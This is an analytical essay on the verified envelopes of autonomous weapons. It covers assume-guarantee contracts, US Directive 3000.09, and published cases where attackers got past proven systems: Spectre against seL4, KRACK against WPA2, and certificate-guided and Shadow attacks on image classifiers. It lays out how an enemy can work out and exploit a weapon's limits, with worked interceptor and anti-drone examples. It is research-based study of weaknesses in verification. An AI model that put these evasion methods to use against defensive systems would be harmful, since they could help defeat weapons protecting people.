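# Attacks just outside a weapon's verified envelope, and whether secrecy prevents them

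## What a verified envelope is, and why its guarantee is conditional

A weapon's verified envelope is the range of conditions in which its designers have proved that it behaves as intended. The envelope has limits on such things as target speed, weather, the number of attackers and the quality of the radar picture. An enemy can deliberately exceed some of these limits, and one who learns them, from a leaked document or by watching the weapon work, also learns how to make the proof stop applying. Armed forces tend to keep such limits secret. Whether secrecy prevents these attacks or only postpones them depends on what a proof about a weapon establishes.

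The problem is most serious for autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no more action by an operator. The definition covers weapons with a human supervisor who can call off an attack, if the weapon can attack without further human input. It excludes a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft, because the pilot chose the target. A crew can stop and think when an enemy does something odd, but software that picks its own targets responds as its training and programming lead it to, so its developers have to establish beforehand how it will behave.

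### Proof, trial and the missing enemy

Suppose a gun defends a base against drones by firing a shell that takes half a second to arrive and bursts where the drone will be if it keeps its present course and speed. The burst destroys anything within 5 metres. A drone whose acceleration never exceeds $a$ can stray from the predicted point by at most $\frac{1}{2}at^2$ in a time $t$, which is exactly 5 metres when $a$ is 40 metres per second squared (about four times gravity) and $t$ is half a second. So the shell destroys every drone that accelerates at no more than 40 metres per second squared, whatever path it flies.

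That is a proof, though a very small one. It covers infinitely many flight paths, including ones nobody has thought of, but only if a condition holds. The property proved ("the shell destroys the drone") is the guarantee. The enemy actions and conditions under which the proof holds make up the assumption set, $A$, and the edge of the verified envelope is the edge of $A$.

A trial gives statistical evidence instead of proof. If the gun's makers fire at 200 target drones and destroy them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Because they used a real shell and a real radar, they have also learned things the arithmetic left out, such as that the fuze works in the cold. But the 1.5% applies only to drones that fly like the ones on the range, so it doesn't cover a pilot who picks a path because the shell will miss it. A weapon's tested envelope is the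 set of conditions in which it has worked in trials but has not been proven to work.

Neither method can include the actual enemy. Testers can take the gun and radar to the range and try them in some bad weather, but the enemy may not yet have decided what to build, and will make some decisions only after seeing the gun in action. On the range, he is represented by a target drone that the makers' own staff fly to a script, and in the proof by the number 40. Both are adversary models, the part of $A$ that describes what the enemy can do and how he will behave. Whether the enemy must stay within the limit of 40 depends on where the number comes from. He cannot exceed it if no drone airframe could survive more, but nothing prevents him from exceeding it if 40 is only the most that intelligence officers have seen so far, or the most the shell could cope with.

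### The contract (A, G)

Computer scientists write a conditional promise of this sort as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair $(A, G)$: if the environment satisfies $A$, the component delivers $G$. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, formalised the theory in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their basic unit is the state, meaning one complete assignment of values to all the variables in play. A state $s$ satisfies the contract when

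$$s \in \overline{A} \cup G$$

that is, when $s$ lies outside $A$ or inside $G$. A component implements the contract when every state it allows satisfies it. Put the other way round, only one thing can breach the contract: a case inside $A$ in which $G$ fails. The gun gives an example of each combination.

| What the drone does in the half second | Distance from the burst | Inside A? | Destroyed? | Contract met? |
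|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves at 30 throughout | 3.75 m | yes | yes | yes |
| Swerves at 30 throughout, and the fuze fails | 3.75 m | yes | no | no |
| Swerves at 60 for a tenth of a second, then flies straight | 2.7 m | no | yes | yes |
| Swerves at 60 throughout | 7.5 m | no | no | yes |

The last row matters most in a war. The gun misses and the drone gets through, but the contract is intact, so an auditor who checked the gun against its specification would find no fault. The third row shows that a weapon does not have to fail outside its envelope. The gun will still shoot down many drones that break the limit of 40, but this is no longer guaranteed.

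A contract is therefore less useful the narrower its assumption $A$ is. If $A$ is empty, every component implements the contract. Kastenbaum and colleagues say that one contract refines another if it has an equal or looser assumption and an equal or stronger guarantee. Designers want the loosest assumption they can get, but the guarantee is harder to meet under a looser assumption. To extend the gun's guarantee to drones that swerve at 80, its makers would need a burst radius of 10 metres, or they would have to cut the shell's flight time to about 0.35 seconds by letting the drone come closer before firing. The edge of $A$ falls where the makers decide not to make further changes of this kind.

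Real weapons have many components, each with a contract of its own, and the contracts lean on one another. The arithmetic above took for granted that the radar fixes the drone's position and speed without error. Let the position be wrong by up to 1 metre. The 5-metre burst now has to cover the radar's error as well as the swerve, which leaves 4 metres for the swerve, and the permitted acceleration drops from 40 to 32. The radar's own contract might run: if background noise stays below a certain level, the position error stays below 1 metre. Kastenbaum and colleagues give the rule for joining two such contracts. The joint guarantee is $G_1 \cap G_2$ and the joint assumption is

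$$A' = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{G_1 \cap G_2}$$

which in practice means that the outside world has to supply only what the components do not already supply to each other. Here the shell's need for an accurate position drops off the list, because the radar provides it. What remains is a limit on noise and a limit on acceleration. Too much noise then removes the guarantee from the shell, although the shell itself has nothing wrong with it.

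### From a model to a real weapon

So far the proof has been about an equation, and the enemy does not fight equations. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state what has to hold for a result about a model to become a fact about a machine. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, that is, software that senses and acts on the physical world, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's flight control. They write:

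$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

Here $m$ is the model and $x$ is the material that went into it before deployment, such as training data or calibration logs. The real system is $w$, the conditions it meets in operation are $e$, and $u$ is all four together. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". So if the model has the property $\hat{G}$ and the assumptions hold for this particular pairing of model and reality, then the real system has the property $G$.

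For the gun, the left-hand term is three lines of school physics, which an enemy cannot change, but he can affect the middle term. The implication holds in only one direction, so when $u$ fails to satisfy $A$, the formula yields no conclusion about the real gun, good or bad.

The $A$ in this formula covers the accuracy of the model as well as what the enemy might do. If cold air slows the shell so that it takes 0.55 seconds to arrive, a drone that keeps within the limit of 40 can be 6 metres from the burst and survive. Li and colleagues' own example comes from machine learning. Some safety monitors assume that the data a system meets in use follow the same distribution as its calibration data. When the distribution shifts, the monitor's stated confidence is no longer valid.

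Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, dated 2014 to 2024, on control, verification and runtime assurance (checking a system while it runs). They sorted the assumptions using 14 labels, sometimes giving an assumption more than one, for a total of 637. Of these, 53.8% concerned modelling, mainly how the system was simplified and whether the simplification was accurate. External constraints made up 19.0%, physical conditions 18.7%, and sensing and perception together only 8.5%. One of the 14 labels, for the environment and other agents, accounted for 7.1%, and assumptions about an enemy would naturally fall under it.

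Perception assumptions turned up less often behind safety guarantees than behind claims about feasibility or performance, which is odd, because missing or misreading an obstacle is a common way for such a system to do harm. Assumptions about neural networks were rare everywhere. Most papers that used a network treated it as a generic smooth function and didn't describe its particular behaviour. Assumptions can be stated explicitly, though. Li and colleagues single out a control paper by Yang and Ozay whose safety guarantee holds only if no more than a fixed number of measurements are missing from any sequence of a given length, so a reader knows exactly what would void it. For a weapon that finds its own targets, the stages that Li and colleagues found least documented are the ones that decide what counts as a target. An unwritten assumption is still part of $A$, and the guarantee lapses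 when it fails, but the owner has no record of that part of the envelope's edge.

The survey excluded security research for practical reasons, so its guarantees mostly concern noise, wear and awkward starting positions, and only 1% of the guarantee labels were for security. It therefore cannot show whether people who design against attackers state their adversary models any better. Li and colleagues also warn that their broad "abstraction" label may include assumptions about sensing, that page limits may explain some omissions, and that published papers may not resemble engineering practice. They excluded assumptions that no observation could contradict, such as the assumption that the environment behaves reasonably. "The enemy will behave as expected" is also untestable until someone specifies the expected behavior.

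### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 requires verification, validation and realistic testing that will give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and malfunctions.

In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required measures that "will ensure" proper functioning against adaptive adversaries, and the phrase about countermeasures was absent. In a commentary on the new text published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre called the move from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. It is also a more honest one, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will perform against an opponent who adapts. The added phrase requires testers to consider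 countermeasures, but only "realistic and practicable" ones. That limit is itself an adversary model, because someone has to judge before the war what an enemy will find practicable during it.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its developers expect countermeasures that differ substantially from those the earlier approval was based on. As worded, this rule does not cover an unmodified weapon facing a changed enemy. That case falls under a looser duty to monitor whether changes in the system or its surroundings call for more testing. The directive also exempts several classes of weapon from senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases by shooting down incoming threats. The invented gun would be exempt if an operator supervised it, but it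 would still have to meet the testing requirements.

Testers of weapons that use AI must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram them with new data. The drafters evidently expected that some faults would be found only in the field. Operators need training and doctrine that let them understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy, a requirement that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) highlights. So a fair number of people must know roughly where the envelope ends.

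The January 2023 directive may not last. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Hegseth, warning that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly-fire or civilian-harm incidents so that the United States would lose its bases abroad (Gallego 2026). News coverage up to early December 2026 does not mention a reissued directive, so the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, though a revision could have gone unreported.

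Practice may also lag behind written policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the 10 reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the auditors were measuring against a separate 2021 memo on responsible AI, but the answers about monitoring still matter because monitoring is how an owner would find out that the enemy had left the envelope.

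The directive does not require a formal proof. In the directive, "verification" means checking, by any method, that a system meets its specification. For weapons, the method is mostly trials and simulation. Most fielded weapons therefore have a tested envelope rather than a proved one, even where engineers have proved properties of part of the software.

The argument about attacks from outside the envelope applies to both proved and tested envelopes. A proved envelope has an exact limit, such as the number 40 in a document, whereas the limit of a tested envelope is gradual. Its makers have trial results for certain speeds, ranges and weather conditions, interpolate between them, and guess beyond the last trial. An enemy who goes beyond the trials faces a weapon that might still work, as in the third row of the table, but nobody, including its owner, has seen it work in those conditions.

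## How an assumption becomes a target

An enemy has no interest in breaking a contract for its own sake. He wants to do a certain amount of damage and to pay as little as possible for it. Let $w$ stand for everything he can choose about an attack, such as how his drones fly, how many he sends and on what kind of night. Let $c(w)$ be the cost to him and $L(w)$ the loss to the defender. If he needs a loss of at least $\ell$, he has to solve

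$$\min_{w \,\notin\, A} \; c(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(w) \ge \ell$$

In words, he looks for the cheapest action outside the assumption set that does enough harm.

The condition $w \notin A$ helps the attacker. If the proof is right, no action inside $A$ does enough harm, so his answer would lie outside $A$ whether or not he knew about it. Knowing $A$ lets him rule out that whole region without losing a drone.

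All this assumes that the guarantee covers the harm the attacker wants to cause. The gun's guarantee is that the shell destroys the drone. An attacker who only wants the base to run out of shells can send cheap drones that satisfy every assumption, and he succeeds even if all of them are shot down. From here on, "loss" means that the guarantee fails.

### Why leaving the envelope may not be enough

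An enemy must leave $A$ to defeat the weapon, but leaving $A$ does not guarantee success. The drone that swerved at 60 for a tenth of a second broke the limit of 40, and the gun still destroyed it. The weapon starts to fail either at the edge of $A$, where the makers' proof stops, or somewhere beyond it.

How much an enemy learns from a leak depends on the distance between the proven limit and the point where the weapon actually fails. Suppose the gun's shell destroys anything within 7 metres, but its makers cautiously put 5 metres in the proof. The proof is valid but loose. An enemy who steals the file sees a limit of 40 and builds a drone that manages 45. The drone strays 5.6 metres from the burst and is destroyed, so he has paid for a better drone and gained nothing. If the makers had used 7 metres, the file would give a limit of 56, and he would know that a drone capable of 57 can survive.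 The owner has good reason to want the tighter proof because it covers more drones, but it also reveals exactly where the weapon fails.

Researchers who certify image-recognition software have defined this distance formally. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines a "perfect" certificate as the tightest bound computable with full information about the software, and measures how far the usual certificate, computed from limited queries, falls short of it. A weapon's owner can seldom do this calculation, so he may know that his proof is loose but not by how much.

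### Bounds, rules and missing dimensions

An enemy can leave $A$ by exceeding a bound, breaking a behavioural rule, or using a dimension missing from the model. These methods differ in the resources they require and in how likely the owner is to have thought of them.

A bound is a number, like the gun's limit of 40 or the radar's limit on noise. To exceed it, an attacker needs more of something, such as airframe strength, jamming power or drones attacking at once. The price usually rises with every step past the limit, and the owner's intelligence staff have some chance of detecting the new equipment in advance.

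A behavioural rule describes what the enemy will do with equipment he already has. The makers may assume that his missiles arrive singly, or that he won't sacrifice one aircraft to save another. Such rules tend to come from his past behaviour or from the need to keep the proof manageable. Breaking one may require only a change of orders.

The gun's proof also has no variable for temperature. It assumes air at one temperature, but colder air slows the shell, so a drone within the limit of 40 can survive. An enemy who attacks on a cold night can therefore get his drone through while staying within every limit in the makers' file. This gap is hard for the owner to guard because temperature appears nowhere in the file. It is also the gap that a stolen file helps with least, since a thief would have to notice the omission, and an enemy who has never seen the file may find the gap by attacking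 in January.

### An interceptor and a late turn

A hypothetical interceptor shows how much it matters which verified limit an attack goes beyond. The interceptor meets an incoming missile head-on and has to hit it directly. It can accelerate sideways at 80 m/s², but it takes 0.4 seconds to sense the missile's turn and respond. Its makers have verified it against missiles that turn at up to 50 m/s² and begin to turn at least 2 seconds before impact.

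A turn at 50 m/s² begun $t$ seconds before impact carries the missile $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 50\,t^2 = 25t^2$ metres away from its old line. The interceptor has $t - 0.4$ seconds in which to follow, so it can cover $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 80\,(t-0.4)^2 = 40(t-0.4)^2$ metres. It hits whenever

$$40(t-0.4)^2 \ge 25t^2$$

At $t = 2$ the missile moves 100 metres and the interceptor can cover 102.4, so the interceptor hits with 2.4 metres to spare. The margin grows if the turn begins earlier, because the interceptor's reach grows faster than the missile's displacement. The guarantee therefore holds for every missile that satisfies both assumptions. The table adds four missiles that violate at least one of them.

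| Missile's acceleration | Turn begins before impact | Missile moves | Interceptor can cover | Inside A? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s² | 2 s | 100 m | 102.4 m | yes | hit |
| 55 m/s² | 2 s | 110 m | 102.4 m | no | escapes by 7.6 m |
| 50 m/s² | 1.95 s | 95.1 m | 96.1 m | no | hit |
| 50 m/s² | 1 s | 25 m | 14.4 m | no | escapes by 10.6 m |
| 50 m/s² | 0.4 s | 4 m | 0 m | no | escapes by 4 m |

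The missile with 55 m/s² exceeds a bound, which requires a better airframe. The missile that waits until 1 second before impact breaks a behavioural rule. It escapes by a wider margin and needs only new software on the existing airframe, provided that it already carries a sensor to measure how close the interceptor is. Suppose the stronger airframe adds $30,000 to each missile and the software costs $1 million to write. For 1,000 missiles, the enemy pays $30 million for the airframes or $1 million for the software, and the software costs no more for 10,000.

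The proof is nearly tight in both directions. Against a missile that turns 2 seconds before impact, the interceptor starts to fail at 51.2 m/s², just above the assumed 50. Against a missile that turns at 50 m/s², it fails once the turn begins later than about 1.91 seconds before impact, just inside the assumed 2. A missile that turns at 1.95 seconds is therefore outside the envelope but is still intercepted. Turning too late also reduces the missile's advantage. Turning at about 1.07 seconds gains the most, 10.7 metres, while turning at 0.4 seconds gains only 4. A small warhead with a reach of 5 metres would let the interceptor destroy the last missile in the table too.

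A hidden margin is worth having where each further step costs the enemy money, so a looser proof would have protected the airframe limit better than the timing rule. If the makers had assumed only 45 m/s², an enemy might have paid for a missile that reached 48 and lost it. If they had assumed a turn at least 4 seconds out, he would have gained little from turning at 3.5 seconds, but he could have set the software to 3, 2 and then 1 at almost no extra cost apart from the missiles he lost on the way.

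After the enemy's code change, the makers would have to change hardware to restore the guarantee against a turn at 1 second. They would have to cut the lag from 0.4 to about 0.21 seconds or raise the interceptor's acceleration from 80 to about 139 m/s².

The algebra also assumes a single missile making one steady turn, an assumption the makers may never have written down. It doesn't cover two missiles flying close together, or one that turns and then turns back.

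### Proofs that stood while the system fell

Public accounts of an enemy getting around a formal proof about a weapon are hard to find, partly because most weapons have an envelope that was only tested, not proved. Such attacks are better documented in software, because researchers publish both the proofs and the attacks.

In 2013 Murray and colleagues proved that seL4, a small operating system kernel (the part that controls all the other programs on a machine), keeps one program's secrets from another. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024), it was the first such proof for a high-performance kernel fit for industrial use. The proof is 200,000 lines long, for a kernel of 8,700 lines. Four years later researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that exploits how modern processors save time by guessing which way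 a program will branch and running ahead on the guess. If a secret determines the branch, the guess leaves small differences in how long operations take, and an attacker who measures them can work out the secret.

Nobody had found a mistake in the proof. It set out which flows of information the kernel allowed, but its model left out execution time. Böhme classifies the case differently, as an "unknown unknown", meaning a property that nobody knew a secure system needed until an attacker exploited its absence. His classification makes the repair look harder. The missing property, that a program's running time must not depend on secrets, is easy to state in English. To prove it, though, the seL4 project would have to define it separately for each way a processor can leak information through timing. One definition would cover the branches behind Spectre and another the memory caches behind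 Meltdown, a related flaw, and future processors will probably need more. Böhme describes a guarantee that no longer held, but no theft from a working seL4 system.

KRACK, an attack on the WPA2 standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, had a different cause. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Both sides then encrypt each packet with the key and a counter value called a nonce, which must never repeat under the same key. The device installs the key when the third message arrives. Radio messages get lost, so an access point that receives no reply sends the third message again. An attacker positioned between the two can block the reply. The device then receives the third message again, reinstalls the same key and resets its counter. Its next packets reuse old nonces, and the encryption no longer protects them.

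When Vanhoef and Piessens published their attack on the four-message exchange in 2017, they noted in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the exchange was 14 years old and that researchers had proved it secure. The proofs showed that the key stays private and that each side is who it claims to be, and both remained true during the attack. According to the Black Hat conference version of the paper, the fault was that the proofs did not cover when a device should install the key.

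The encryption had its own proof, which holds as long as no nonce repeats. Under Kastenbaum and colleagues' rule for joining contracts, one component can discharge another's assumption only with something it guarantees. The key exchange guaranteed that the key was private, but not that a device would install it only once. So nothing discharged the encryption's assumption about nonces, and hardly anyone noticed for 14 years. Both proofs were sound, but neither team of provers had to check whether the key exchange met that assumption.

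The first patches didn't fully fix KRACK. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found variants that bypassed their own countermeasures. The updated Wi-Fi standard still allowed an attacker to force devices to reinstall the key shared by everyone on a network, according to the abstract reprinted in The Register (2018), and some vendors' patches had flaws of their own. In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model of the standard detailed enough to exhibit KRACK, and proved that certain countermeasures stop it. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and the model covers its main mechanisms together, including the key exchange and the encryption, because the flaw lay in how they interacted. The model also drops the usual assumption of perfect encryption, so that an attacker in it can exploit a repeated nonce.

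Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for ordinary bugs, whereas the researchers studying seL4 and WPA2 were looking for an attack. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* covers IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. By reviewing and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the verification altogether.

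Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quoted the finding that these bugs came from violations of a wide range of assumptions on which the verified components relied. Faria (2017) replied that this alone could mislead, and quoted more of the paper by Fonseca and colleagues. All the bugs were where verified code met something else: in the specification, in the auxiliary tools, or in the "shim layer", the thin unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues had spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols themselves and found none, whereas unverified systems of the same kind had known bugs. Jones objected that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers spent the same resources on some other method of checking.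 That is a good objection, and the study doesn't answer it. But the finding about location still holds, and an attacker can use it to focus on the places where verified code meets something else rather than on the protocols. In a weapon, these places would include the link between a proved guidance algorithm and the radar that feeds it.

Lecture notes from MIT, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list the unverified parts that such a system depends on. They include the operating system that sends its messages, the program that checks the proof, and the specification, which may be too weak or too strong. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports similar gaps in later work on software for shared, trustworthy services. The implementation contained bugs that verifying the specification could not reveal, and some safety violations existed only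 in the specification. The developers had tested the software extensively and were surprised at how many bugs they first noticed while writing the specification and comparing it with the code. The most systematic way they found to align the two was to check recorded runs of the real program against the specification.

### Attacks that start from the certificate

In these cases the attackers and bug-hunters worked out for themselves where a proof ended. Image classifiers, which assign labels such as "stop sign" to pictures, allow a more direct test because some of them output their envelope with every answer.

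Small deliberate changes to a picture, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong label. Certified classifiers respond with a guarantee: no change smaller than a radius $r$ will alter the label. This is an assume-guarantee contract in which $A$ is "the change is smaller than $r$" and $G$ is "the label stays the same". A common way of computing $r$ is randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of the picture, each with random noise of strength $\sigma$ added, and takes the most common label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then

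$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. The measure of size here is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the picture.

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the certified radius to guide an attack. The attacker works out which direction of change most weakens the classifier's preference for the right label, then takes a step slightly longer than $r$, since a shorter one could not change the label. He repeats this with the radius at each new point until the label flips. The wrong label now has a certified radius too, so he can move back towards the original picture by that distance and be sure that the label stays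 wrong. Repeating this second step makes the total change smaller and harder to detect. The researchers note that landing outside the certified region is "necessary but not sufficient" for success, as it was for the enemy of the gun.

They compared the method with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that makes many small steps without using certificates. The table gives results with noise of 0.5 on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). "Distance past the edge" is how much the successful change exceeded the certified radius.

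| Pictures | Attack | Success rate | Distance past the edge | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | guided by certificates | 90% | 82% | 0.34 s |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 96% | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | guided by certificates | 91% | 56% | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 72% | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | guided by certificates | 63% | 127% | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 211% | 51.46 s |

The attacker who reads the certificates finds smaller changes, and he finds them four to eleven times faster. On ImageNet he also fails more often, and because the distances and times count only successes, part of his lead there may come from which pictures he managed to attack. Even his best results were at least 56% beyond the certified edge. Either the certificates are loose or better attacks exist, and we can't tell which from these results. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network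 Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Measured robustness exceeded the certified figure in every test, by up to 30 percentage points, but the two figures use different measures of attack size and different denominators, so the comparison is only rough.

Cullen and colleagues concluded that owners should treat certificates as highly confidential. They also showed that hiding the certificate alone achieves nothing if the classifier still publishes its probabilities, because anyone who has those and $\sigma$ can recompute $r$ from the formula above. Their attack still outperformed other attacks when the attacker had to estimate $\sigma$. The remaining defence is to release only the label. They expect this to make an attack take much more effort without stopping a determined attacker, who could train a copy of the classifier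 and study that. They left testing this defence to later work.

A map of strong and weak points is more useful to an attacker than a single radius. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, attacked programs that label every pixel of a picture, as a self-driving car does to tell road from pedestrian. They computed a certified radius for each pixel and concentrated the permitted change on the pixels with the smallest radii. This reduced the programs' accuracy by up to 50% more than PGD did with the same amount of change. On one set of photographs, a program that normally labelled 95% of pixels correctly labelled 41% correctly under attack with the better of two existing defences, and 22% with the other, which came with a certificate. A weapon's file that lists the safety margin of each component would give an enemy the same kind of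 map.

### Going round the radius

All of those attackers accepted the classifier's way of measuring a change and tried to exceed the bound by a small amount. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) ignored that measure in *Breaking certified defenses*. They noticed that a change can be very large by the $\ell_2$ measure and still look natural if it is smooth and affects all the colours alike, as a soft shadow does. Their Shadow Attack searches for changes of this kind that make the classifier give nearly all the noisy copies of a picture the same wrong label, so that it issues a certificate for its mistake.

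Against smoothed classifiers, a version of the attack that changed all the colours equally succeeded on 98.5% of the pictures for which the classifier gave an answer, and a looser version succeeded on all of them. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, the doctored pictures received a stronger guarantee than the untouched ones, with an average certified radius of 0.65 against 0.47. On ImageNet at the same noise, the doctored pictures averaged 0.38 and the untouched ones 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked classifiers that use interval bound propagation, which computes the worst effect of a change layer by layer through the network. Among the smaller of those networks, at the larger of the two radii tested, about 28% of untouched pictures received a correct label and a certificate, while about 33% of doctored pictures received a wrong label and a certificate.

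As they point out, the certificates are "still technically correct". Each one rules out a small change from a differently labelled picture, and the attacker had made a large change. Using such a certificate as a signal would be dangerous in a weapon. An autonomous weapon could check, before it fires, whether it is well inside its envelope, and an enemy who can shape what its sensors receive might be able to make that check pass.

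*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) had departed further from the threat model. In its attack, a program synthesises images of handwritten digits from scratch, and the attacker keeps those that people read correctly and the classifier gets wrong. A limit on how far a picture may be altered does not apply to these images, because they have no original. The attack bypassed two certified defences, one of which could certify 94.2% of ordinary test pictures.

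Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem in *Position* that when an attacker changes every value in a picture a little, the certified $\ell_2$ radius shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and the square root of that is about 55. A radius of 0.5 therefore stops protecting the picture once every value changes by more than 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is between two and three of the 256 steps a screen displays, and few viewers would notice it. An attack that makes such a change might fail, but the certificate no longer rules it out.

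They also object more broadly that a certificate doesn't show whether the label is right. A classifier that gave every picture the same label with 75% probability would certify all of them. They accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but argue that people hear "guarantee" and stop taking other precautions.

Tuning a design to earn a good certificate can move it away from what stops attacks. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) found that, when a classifier must also stay accurate, the settings that earn high certified robustness differ greatly from those that defeat attackers who can only query it. A maker who tunes a weapon to pass its proof might face the same conflict.

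None of these researchers made a sound certificate false. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) calls the certification algorithm "unassailable" and describes an attacker who looks for another route. Many parties train a model together, and a defender uses certification to catch tampering. Certification is slow, so the defender can check only a few samples, and the attacker tries to produce a compromised model that looks normal on those. One version of the attack failed because the model labelled the samples correctly but its certified accuracy stayed poor, which a defender would have noticed.

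### Böhme's theory, and whether proof is worth having

Böhme attributes such cases to the difference between the model that people prove things about and the running system that attackers target. An attacker can break one of the model's assumptions, or work at a level of detail the model leaves out, without invalidating anything proved about the model. He lists nine obstacles to any reliable statement about a system's security. Some concern choosing and defining the properties to prove, others concern the reasoning itself, and the rest are social, such as the need to trust the tools that do the checking.

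His strongest evidence on assumptions comes from Bognar and colleagues, who studied two small processors designed to run sensitive code in isolation. Both designs had proofs of security. They extracted nine assumptions behind the proofs, among them that all components use keys of the same size and that software inside the protected area cannot reach memory outside it. For each of the nine, they demonstrated an attack that exploited its failure. In the terms of the enemy's problem, they used the assumption set as a list of candidates for $w$. Most assumptions about the physical world would be harder to break. For example, an attacker cannot break an assumption about the strength of a missile's airframe by finding a bug in it.

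Böhme concludes that people must assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. His argument rests on examples and on known limits of logic, so it supports the assumption but doesn't prove that a particular system is breakable. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had gone further in 1979, arguing that program verification was bound to fail. They said that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read it, use it and try to break it, and that nobody does this for the long and tedious proofs of programs.

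He replies first that formally verified software such as seL4 and the compiler CompCert is among the most secure ever built. Writing the proof removes many bugs, and the finished proof excludes whole classes of attack. It also leaves a precise list of assumptions and properties, which gives critics something definite to attack. In the enemy's problem, a proof removes every action inside $A$ from the enemy's list, so its value depends on the price of the cheapest action left. The interceptor's proof removed a great many missile paths but left the enemy one that cost $1 million in software. If the interceptor's makers had been able to cover late turns as well, the enemy would have had to buy the airframes.

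Böhme proposes that the people who verify a system deliberately do what De Millo and his colleagues thought would never happen. They would prove the system secure under stated assumptions, then attack the real system. When an attack succeeds, they would find which assumption, property or piece of reasoning was at fault, change it until the model shows the attack too, repair the system and prove it secure again. They would stop when nobody can find another attack. Something close to this happened with KRACK between 2017 and 2020, when Vanhoef and Piessens were the attackers and other researchers supplied the better model.

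A weapon's owner can run the same loop with his own staff playing the enemy. How long the loop runs depends on how hard they look for flaws, and Böhme notes that this depends on their incentives. A system may appear secure only because nobody has had reason to attack it. He recommends prizes and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) to give people a reason to look. But in peacetime few outsiders can get near a weapon, and the people with the strongest motive to find its flaws work for the enemy and will not report them to its owner.

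## How an enemy learns where the envelope ends

An enemy can find the edge of a weapon's envelope through a leak or by probing. In a leak, he gets hold of papers, people or equipment that reveal it. In probing, he attacks the weapon and watches how it responds. A leaked file shows him the edge of the assumption set as the makers wrote it down, while probing shows him where the weapon actually starts to fail.

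### Papers and the people who handle them

Some of a weapon's limits are written down before it is built. A government that wants the anti-drone gun has to tell manufacturers what the gun must shoot down, so its tender might ask for one that can destroy drones accelerating at up to 40 m/s². Anyone who reads the tender learns that number, but would need the test report to learn whether the finished gun exceeds it. Export sales spread this knowledge further, because each foreign customer needs manuals, trained crews and usually its own trials, and may later change sides or lose a depot to an enemy.

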